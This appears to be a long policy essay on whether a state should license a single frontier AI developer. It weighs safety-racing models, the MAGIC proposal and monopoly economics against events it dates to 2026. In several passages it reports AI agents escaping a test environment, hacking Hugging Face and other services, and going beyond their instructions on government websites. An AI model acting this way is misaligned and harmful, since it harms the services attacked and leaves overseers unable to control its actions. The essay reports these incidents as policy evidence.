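# Whether a State Should License a Single Frontier AI Developer

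## What a sole licence for frontier AI would mean

A sole licence for frontier AI would give one organisation the legal right to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and ban anyone else from building them. States have reserved other activities, such as lotteries and telephone networks, for a single operator, and some researchers now propose something similar for AI. Most of them fear what several developers might produce if they race each other. There is also a commercial argument that one large developer would waste less money or serve the nation's industry better.

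Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. This excludes specialized systems such as chess programs and weather models, however capable they are. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, uses much the same definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and notes that the benchmark moves. A system at the frontier this year will probably be behind it next year if it doesn't change.

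A sole licence combines a licence with an exclusive right, and the organisation that holds it is the licensee. A licence is the state's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as driving a car or selling alcohol. An exclusive right is a promise to its holder that nobody else may do the same thing. Either can exist without the other. Everyone who passes the driving test gets a driving licence, and a patent holder can keep rivals from making an invention without showing that it is safe.

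### Ordinary licensing, nationalisation and market power

Under ordinary licensing, any developer that meets set standards receives permission. Strict standards might leave only one developer qualified, but any other that later met them would also receive a licence. Under a sole licence, the state would refuse a second developer even if its safety record were better than the licensee's. A defender of the sole licence has to justify that refusal, since good standards alone do not require it.

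Nationalisation in its traditional sense, as *Soft Nationalization* defines it, means that a government takes private assets into state ownership. States also have many weaker forms of influence over companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and national-security vetoes. None of these makes any company the only lawful developer. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The bill would cover any AI or advanced robotics firm with gross receipts above $200 million, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*. The state would own much of these companies, but none would have exclusivity because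 they would go on competing.

A government could also secure exclusivity without buying any AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how an American president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took all the computing power needed for frontier training, nobody outside its project could train a frontier system. Whether the Act allows this without the involvement of Congress or the courts is contested.

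A monopoly won in the market is also different, because the law does not keep competitors out. In September 2026 David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they already held a duopoly at the frontier. His post, which Townhall reprinted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), argued against giving them regulatory help, since they could slow down without anyone's permission if they thought their models were dangerous. Even if he was right about their position, a third company could legally try to catch up with them, which a sole licence would forbid.

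### Who might hold the licence

The simplest candidate is a private company under state supervision. Its shareholders keep it, and officials inspect its security and approve its larger training runs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's single-company model belongs in this family. The licence need not cover the whole business of AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that many companies could adapt one project's models to particular uses and compete to sell access to them, which would confine the monopoly to building the underlying system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.)

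A second possibility is a merger of the existing companies, which would pool their chips and researchers. The result might not be a single effort. Forethought warns that teams inside one project could still race each other, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether a national project would be one enormous programme or several within one organisation. A merger also wouldn't stop new companies from entering the field, so it becomes a sole licence only when the state bans others from developing frontier AI.

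The state could instead run the project itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions taking over domestic developers, building a separate government project, or forming a partnership with private firms. It adds that a successful project would probably have to prevent unauthorised development elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is wise, but sketches how such a project might be governed, with Congress empowering a board of technical experts to approve or refuse new training runs. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, but that he thought this unlikely on the current path.

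The last option is an international body. *Taking control* (2023) proposes one, called MAGIC, with an exclusive mandate for frontier research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a joint global project as one possible exit from a treaty restricting AI development, and assumes the treaty would still restrict everyone outside the project. Forethought has examined an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat was the consortium that states set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. A US-led coalition of allies would be a smaller version of such a body.

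The form of the licensed project matters for security as well as legitimacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project as potentially the most secure, an allied one next and a corporate one last. It also warns that a national project could undermine democracy at home and look like a threat to other states. The most secure form might therefore also be the one that most alarms other states.

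### What the law would have to forbid

A sole licence would prohibit everyone except the licensee from developing frontier AI, so the law would have to define what counts as frontier AI. Legislators could set the threshold at an amount of computation or a level of capability.

A compute threshold is the easier of the two to apply, because developers know roughly how many calculations a training run will take before they start it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers through a vast series of these calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or a hundred trillion trillion. Companies that crossed it only had to report to the government, and the order was revoked in January 2025. Under a sole licence, every developer except the licensee would be banned from crossing a threshold of this kind.

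A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose that better techniques halve the computation needed for a given result every year. Three years after a legislature writes a limit of 10^26 into law, a developer could legally reach the same result with an eighth of that amount. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore prefers "effective compute", which counts gains in efficiency along with raw computation. This measure is a better guide to what a model can do, but it is harder to base a prohibition on because somebody has to estimate how efficient a developer's methods are, and developers have good reason to keep those methods secret.

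A legal threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a company could break such a law without knowing it. By the time the company found out, some of the harm might already be possible. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that someone could steal a model its developer has used only internally, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape control before training ends. Developers' own safety policies show how hard it is to define such a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic had yet to specify which capabilities would place a model in its fourth safety level, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger action.

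The American government has since tried a threshold based on capability. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, President Trump told agencies to design a classified benchmark of models' skill at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A secret test may be adequate for a voluntary programme, but it would be a poor basis for a ban, because people need to be able to find out in advance what is prohibited. The benchmark also leaves out dangers unrelated to computers, such as biological weapons.

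The frontier also moves, which creates a problem that neither measure solves. If the threshold above which only the licensee may build rises with the best existing system, each advance by the licensee will let everyone else build systems that were considered too dangerous for them the year before. If the threshold stays fixed, the ban will eventually cover systems far below the frontier, and the licensee will have a monopoly over much of ordinary computing. A workable law would probably need a fixed threshold and an authority that can revise it, which would give that authority considerable control over the size of the monopoly.

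### Four tests for an exclusive right

Courts have ruled on exclusive licences before, in Europe notably for gambling, and the tests they apply carry over to AI. Suppose a school wants to protect pupils with nut allergies and gives one caterer the sole right to sell food on its grounds. The first test is suitability, meaning whether the arrangement reduces the danger. It fails this test if the caterer's kitchen is full of peanuts. The second is necessity, which it fails if a no-nuts rule for every seller would protect the children equally well. The third is balance, meaning whether the gain justifies the harm. A tiny reduction in risk would hardly justify doubling the price of lunch. Together, these three tests make up proportionality. A further test is consistency, meaning whether the school's conduct fits its stated aim. If the school leaves a machine selling peanut bars in the corridor,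 or lets its chosen caterer promote them, it probably has some aim other than protecting the children.

### The position in late 2026

More than one company is developing AI at the frontier. In June 2026, Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability. Sacks counts two companies at the front, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five. The Center for American Progress puts the same three companies as Cotra clearly ahead and lists others working on frontier models, including Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot. On any of these counts, an American sole licence would mean stopping or absorbing at least one company already building frontier systems.

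Regulation so far has left all the frontier developers in business. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly bars reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

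Ten days later the government went much further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials were reportedly worried that a way to bypass the safeguards would expose the models' hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

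The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points to the department's published opinions that remote use of software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, he withdrew the controls altogether, the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

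The Center for American Progress argues that these steps add up to de facto licensing. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but says officials now decide in practice what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. Its best evidence is that OpenAI, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called the restriction bad news. OpenAI held the broad launch until it received approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

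It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues, however, that the United States has no licensing of frontier AI and no legal authority to halt it in advance. The disagreement is mostly about whether to judge by written law or by actual practice. Either way, the controls apply to the release of finished models, and every company remains free to train new ones. This is much closer to ordinary licensing without published standards than to a sole licence. Still, the think tank describes how a president could secretly hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Enough decisions of that kind would favour a single developer even if no law named it.

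On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord carries no penalties. Its text leaves open the possibility that the commitments might one day become law, and on 3 December the companies agreed to have the auditors in place by the end of the year, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates the government's dealings with the companies and other groups. It has four leaders, including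 the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, but no budget or statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

No government is known to have granted or formally proposed an exclusive right to develop frontier AI. The closest to an official proposal in the United States is a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the words Hastings-Woodhouse quotes do not include a ban on other developers. Researchers have produced more detailed designs. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, for example, includes a draft treaty in plain English, which no government has put forward.

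## The safety case for a single developer

The safety case starts from the fear that one badly made AI system could do vast, irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Proponents argue that having a single developer would reduce this risk for three reasons. First, competing companies cut corners on safety because a careful company falls behind a careless one. Second, each additional project is another chance of disaster, even if nobody is racing. Third, a project without rivals can stop when its systems begin to look dangerous, while a company that stops today risks losing its customers to a competitor.

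On this view, the same researchers would take more care if no competitor were close behind them. The licensee need not be wiser than the companies it replaces. People who hold this view also doubt that promises are enough. *Taking control* objects that the voluntary safety policies of 2023 let a company break its own commitments if the company itself judged that a competitor was creating unacceptable risks. That exception lets companies abandon their commitments under the competitive pressure those commitments are supposed to resist.

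### How rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry that competing developers will cut corners on safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but the smaller µ is, the more easily a team can win by skimping on precautions.

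A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and this gain matters more to it the more it hates to lose. The cut also adds some risk of disaster, but the added risk leaves the team worse off only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n evenly matched teams. As the number of rivals grows, each team therefore has less reason to be careful, and all of them cut safety further. They settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team's safety is then µ/(en), capped at 1, and the chance of disaster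 is 1 minus that safety level.

Take µ = 2 and e = 1. Two teams would choose complete safety and run no risk at all. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60%. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more about each other, and the same values of µ and e produce these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
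|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These numbers are not forecasts, but the three researchers were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If every team knows where all the others stand, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none when a rival is right behind it. The present situation is uncomfortably close to this, since developers sell access to their models, which lets rivals test them, and on Cotra's count the leaders are only months apart.

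Adding teams can make the outcome safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

The model supports a sole licence less than it first appears to. When teams know nothing about each other's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 would be as careful as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams.

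A bigger gap is that the model assumes any team can have complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough. On that assumption, a lone team would choose complete safety and never fail, because it has nobody to beat. But no real developer knows how to make a frontier system completely safe. The model explains why rivals might take less care than they could, but it doesn't show whether the most careful developer would be careful enough.

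Races do not always end in recklessness, either. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a later two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control can outweigh the benefit of winning. Depending on the values chosen, both players may pause voluntarily, or both may race. In intermediate cases, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will continue. The article applies the model to the United States and China, but two companies could be in the same position. A binding rule would probably help them most in the intermediate cases.

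### Counting the chances of disaster

Only one team finishes in the racing model, but in reality several developers do, and each then has a powerful system that might go wrong. This gives advocates of a single project an argument that holds even if no one is rushing.

Suppose that four companies each build a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the four chances are independent. Each company has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance that all four avoid it is 0.95^4, or 81.5%. That leaves an 18.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. A single project would therefore be safer than the four companies together as long as its own risk stayed below 18.5%, which is more than three times the risk of each company. If racing also raised each company's risk to 8%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 28.4%.

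That argument is strong if the risks are independent, but they probably aren't. Frontier developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so a dangerous flaw in one system may well be present in the others. If half of each company's 5% risk comes from a shared flaw that would affect all four at once, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 12%. If the four systems would always fail together, it falls to 5%, and closing three of the companies would not reduce it.

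The single project would also have the chips and researchers of all four companies it replaced, so it could move faster than any of them. If it built four systems in the time each company would have taken to build one, at a 5% risk each, the chance of catastrophe would be back at 18.5%, because the total risk depends on how many risky systems are built, whoever builds them. Or the project might reach more dangerous capabilities sooner, raising its own risk to 15%. It would then be safer than four independent companies but more dangerous than four that shared half their risk. Pooling might also reduce the risk. If the combined safety researchers got it down to 3%, the single project would be safer than the four companies on any of these assumptions. But a licence that restricts who may build, without limiting how much or how fast, could lose all of its safety benefit.

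The calculation also assumes that any failure would cause a catastrophe, but well-behaved systems from other developers might detect a dangerous system and contain it. If they contained three failures out of four, each company would have a 1.25% chance of causing an uncontained catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of the four did so would be about 4.9%. This is no worse than the 5% risk from a single project with no other systems to contain its failures. Whether containment is realistic depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Attack may well be easier in the case of an engineered pandemic, and if so, other developers' systems would offer little protection.

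Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. He is right that nobody should treat the 5% as a constant. But a defender of the sole licence can agree, because their claim is that competition leads developers to make worse choices.

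### MAGIC, the world's only advanced AI facility

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Ten years later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed having only one developer in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their proposal, the original design for a sole licence in AI, calls for a facility that is exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective.

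A worldwide ban would stop anyone else from doing large training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's later order. Member states would track advanced chips, refuse to export them to countries that did not join, and make cloud-computing companies block any training run above the limit. The limit was severe even when it was proposed, because GPT-4 was already on the market and had taken twenty times as many operations to train (about 2 × 10^25, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Specialized systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would still be allowed.

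MAGIC's focus on safety would depend on its power to stop. It would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would move on, slowly, to more capable systems only if it succeeded. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. No company could easily follow this rule, because its investors and customers would not wait that long.

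For security, MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet and divide its scientists into compartments. The scientists would undergo strict background checks, face prison for leaking secrets, and sign agreements not to do similar work after they left. A treaty, perhaps championed by the United States and China, would make the project collective by having all members share the benefits. The first benefits might be medical and scientific discoveries from narrow systems.

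Hausenloy and colleagues expect a "safety tax", meaning that safer designs will be less capable for the same effort, and they admit to having little evidence that the safer designs work. They concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility, and they offer a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They also accept that the limit on computation would have to fall as methods improved. They do not address whether states would ever agree to the plan or what laws would enforce the ban.

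Those are very large omissions in a design for a sole licence. Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier system is safe, so if MAGIC followed its rule about proof, it might build nothing at the frontier for many years. The result would be close to a general ban, with MAGIC operating as a research institute. If MAGIC were under pressure to produce something, it might instead accept weaker proof.

### What came after MAGIC

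Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, expanded the plan in *Taking control*, first posted in October 2023 and revised in 2025. Miotti kept the single facility and the limit of 10^24 operations, but added a middle tier of less powerful systems that companies could still build under regulation. Those companies would have to produce positive evidence of safety before they started, instead of waiting for an auditor to find a danger. Miotti also proposed an emergency system for halting training or withdrawing a model already in use, with regular drills to time a halt. The simple argument for a single project leaves out the need for such preparation. An organisation with no rivals is free to stop, but it also needs somebody who notices the danger and equipment that works when they give the order.

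In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted in 2025, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership among the American government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and one government leads. The American government would probably make the final decisions, but allies and companies could object, or leave and take their money and expertise with them.

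Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a national one. He ranks it first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, and last for feasibility. He argues that a partnership that controlled most of the world's advanced chips and talent would have a clear lead, and so less reason to rush. He also argues that a project that has to justify its decisions to several governments is less likely to take a wild risk because one person wants to. The first argument fits the version of the racing model in which every team knows the others' strength, because the leader in that version takes more care when its lead is bigger.

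His route to exclusivity is also gentler than MAGIC's. The partners would agree on a pilot, build a large computing cluster and train one frontier model on it. They would expand only if the pilot went well. They could then absorb the remaining private and national projects, with chipmakers selling their best chips preferentially, and eventually exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. Agreements with adversaries would come last. An advantage of this sequence is that the project has to show it can do the work before anyone else has to stop, but for several years it would be another competitor at the frontier and, by the logic of the 5% calculation, another source of risk.

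### Competition and caution in 2026

Until 2026, whether competition weakens caution was mostly a theoretical question. In July of that year, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI stopped some of its work while its rivals carried on, which the safety case predicts a company will be reluctant to do.

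In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's new monitoring system also added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and the company promised not to pass this on to customers. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

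*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's dangers worse, and that the whole industry must slow its improvements in capability so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. Competitors rarely say that they are all going too fast, and this agreement is probably the best evidence for the safety case, because all three have a great deal of money at stake in going fast.

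Anthropic still has an interest in how its evidence about the race is received. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company might favor a slower race out of self-interest. This objection matters for deciding who should set the pace, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the race is dangerous.

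People who had worked on the models were blunter. AFP reported in *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then left the industry in September, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving AI. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the automation of AI research. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, described colleagues who felt trapped because they believed that less conscientious people would take their company's place if it stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if it continued.

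Benton's description closely matches the racing model. But people who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and neither Coxon's charge nor Benton's, as reported, identifies a particular precaution that a company dropped because a rival was gaining. The charges are therefore good evidence of competitive pressure but weaker evidence of its effects.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, they had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government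 sites* (2026). By November it was training frontier models without live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it added that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI paused twice in about three months, at its own expense, which counts against the strong claim that a company with rivals cannot stop. The pauses fit fairly well with a weaker claim, that competition delays and limits them, because both followed incidents and the first left much of the company's training running. A defender of the sole licence would add that a developer with no competitors might have stopped earlier and for longer. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, and a sole licensee could still face pressure from impatient investors or ministers, or from a foreign rival.

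### The reply that rivals also compete on safety

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei describes Anthropic's original aim as a "race to the top", in which companies try to outdo each other on safety. In a small example from September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems as employees have. Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Altman followed within hours, whereas legislation would have taken months or years. His was only a promise, and a fairly small commitment compared with halting a training run, but a sole licensee would have had no rival's promise to match.

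Rivals also have a strong incentive to publicise each other's failures. Amodei made the Hugging Face incident one of his two main arguments for slowing down, and described what a more capable swarm of OpenAI's agents might do. A monopolist would have no well-informed competitors to publicise its failures. Other outsiders can do some of this work. Transluce, an independent evaluator, for example, reported an apparent attempt by OpenAI agents to hack an Education Department website. But an evaluator with only one developer to study has nothing to compare it with, and may depend on that developer for access.

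Competition for staff also matters because it gives researchers a choice of employer. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, though his later resignation shows that the move did not satisfy him. Under MAGIC's rules, a researcher who thought the facility reckless could not do the work more carefully elsewhere, because nobody else would be allowed to do it and his contract would forbid him to try.

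All of this works best on safety that outsiders can see. Customers notice a model that leaks their data, and journalists notice one that hacks a government website. But they can't see how carefully a company runs an experiment on an unreleased model, and the harm from a catastrophe there would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the company. A company gains little by being more careful than its rivals in this hidden work and may lose time, so the case for a single developer is hardest to rebut here.

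## The commercial case for a single developer

The commercial case for a sole licence is that competition is wasteful, whether or not it is dangerous. Several companies now pay to train very similar models, when a single company could train one. A company without rivals could also offer investors a steadier return, which should help it raise the enormous sums that AI requires. And a country that gave all its chips and researchers to one company might sell more abroad than a country whose companies undercut each other. Governments have used similar arguments for railways and telephones. These arguments depend on costs and prices, and the evidence on both improved in October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts before offering shares to the public.

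### When one firm costs less than two

The argument about waste rests on the idea of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. If C(q) is the total cost of producing a quantity q, the market is a natural monopoly when

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give this definition before arguing that AI doesn't meet it.

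AI seems to be a natural monopoly because training a model is expensive and answering one more question with it is cheap. If training costs F and each unit of use costs 20, one firm's total cost is F + 20q. Two firms sharing the same customers would pay for training twice, so having only one saves F. The saving can disappear when a firm reaches the limit of its capacity. In Goldstein and Salib's example, once a ping-pong ball factory is at full capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first company could.

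A firm without rivals can charge more, so lower costs alone do not settle the commercial case for a single developer. If customers will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to supply, a monopolist makes the most money by selling 40 units at a price of 60. It earns 40 on each, or 1,600 before paying the training cost F, and its customers get 800 more in value than they pay. Total surplus, which is the customers' gain plus the firms' profits, is therefore 2,400 − F.

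Suppose a second firm enters, and each firm decides how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given (economists call this Cournot competition). Each sells about 26.7 units, the price falls to about 46.7, and each firm earns about 711 before paying for training. Consumer surplus is about 1,422, so total surplus is about 2,844 − 2F.

Two firms are therefore better than one if F is below about 444. If F is above about 711, the second firm would lose money, so it would stay out even without a ban. Between these figures, a second firm would enter even though its training costs more than its competition is worth, so a ban on entry has an efficiency argument only in this range. The table shows total surplus at three levels of training cost. Its fourth column assumes that a regulator makes the single firm charge the lowest price that covers its costs.

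| Training cost per firm (F) | One firm, unregulated | Two competing firms | One firm, break-even price | Would a second firm enter an unregulated market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,100 | 2,244 | 2,892 | Yes |
| 600 | 1,800 | 1,644 | 2,565 | Yes |
| 900 | 1,500 | 1,044 | 2,208 | No |

Even at a training cost of 600, where the ban raises total surplus by about 156, customers lose about 622. Total surplus rises only because the monopolist gains more than customers lose. A government that cared mainly about customers would not impose such a ban.

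If the state instead holds the price at break-even, one firm is better than two in every row, but the state no longer needs to ban competitors to keep a single supplier. When F is 600, the regulated price is about 28, and a newcomer charging that price could pay for its own training only by winning every customer in the market.

A ban on rivals can make sense when a firm must charge every customer the same price even though some cost more to serve, because a newcomer could take only the customers who cost less. Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of energy, which costs more to supply in the countryside than in cities. But an AI model offered online costs about the same to supply anywhere, so this is a weak reason to ban rival developers.

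### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Sitaraman and Narechania think AI does tend towards monopoly. Their longer article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips, and three companies dominated cloud computing. They expected only one or a few foundation models (general models on which other companies build) to survive in many fields, because training is expensive and a popular product collects data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users.

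Goldstein and Salib reply that a developer can stay slightly behind the leader cheaply. Performance rises slowly as computation increases, so a rival can come close to the best model with a small fraction of the computing power. Methods also improve. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

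They also doubt that data from users gives the leader a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. This requires engineers who can design good problems, and extra customers don't help much. Sitaraman and Narechania wrote before this change and before DeepSeek's release.

Market shares so far support Goldstein and Salib's view. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the leading AI services fell from 66% in July 2025 to 50% in March 2026, when Google's Gemini had 22% and Anthropic's Claude 10%, according to Sensor Tower figures on the website Parameter. If users' data protected the leader, ChatGPT's share should have grown. Web traffic is a partial measure, though, because it leaves out use by businesses that connect to a model through their own software.

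Anthropic's accounts don't fit their argument that training is cheap compared with serving customers. They suggest that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion and answering users' questions perhaps $5 billion. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

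Training may also become much more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of one frontier training run will rise from roughly $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, because developers' demand for computation will grow faster than chip prices fall. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that in April 2024 Amodei expected a run to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

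In the worked example, two firms are better than one as long as training costs less than about five-eighths of what each competitor earns before paying for it (444 out of 711). After serving customers, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion of its half-year revenue left. The $5.9 billion for training was about 43% of that, which favours competition. But the $5.9 billion leaves out researchers' pay and other expenses. With everything included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

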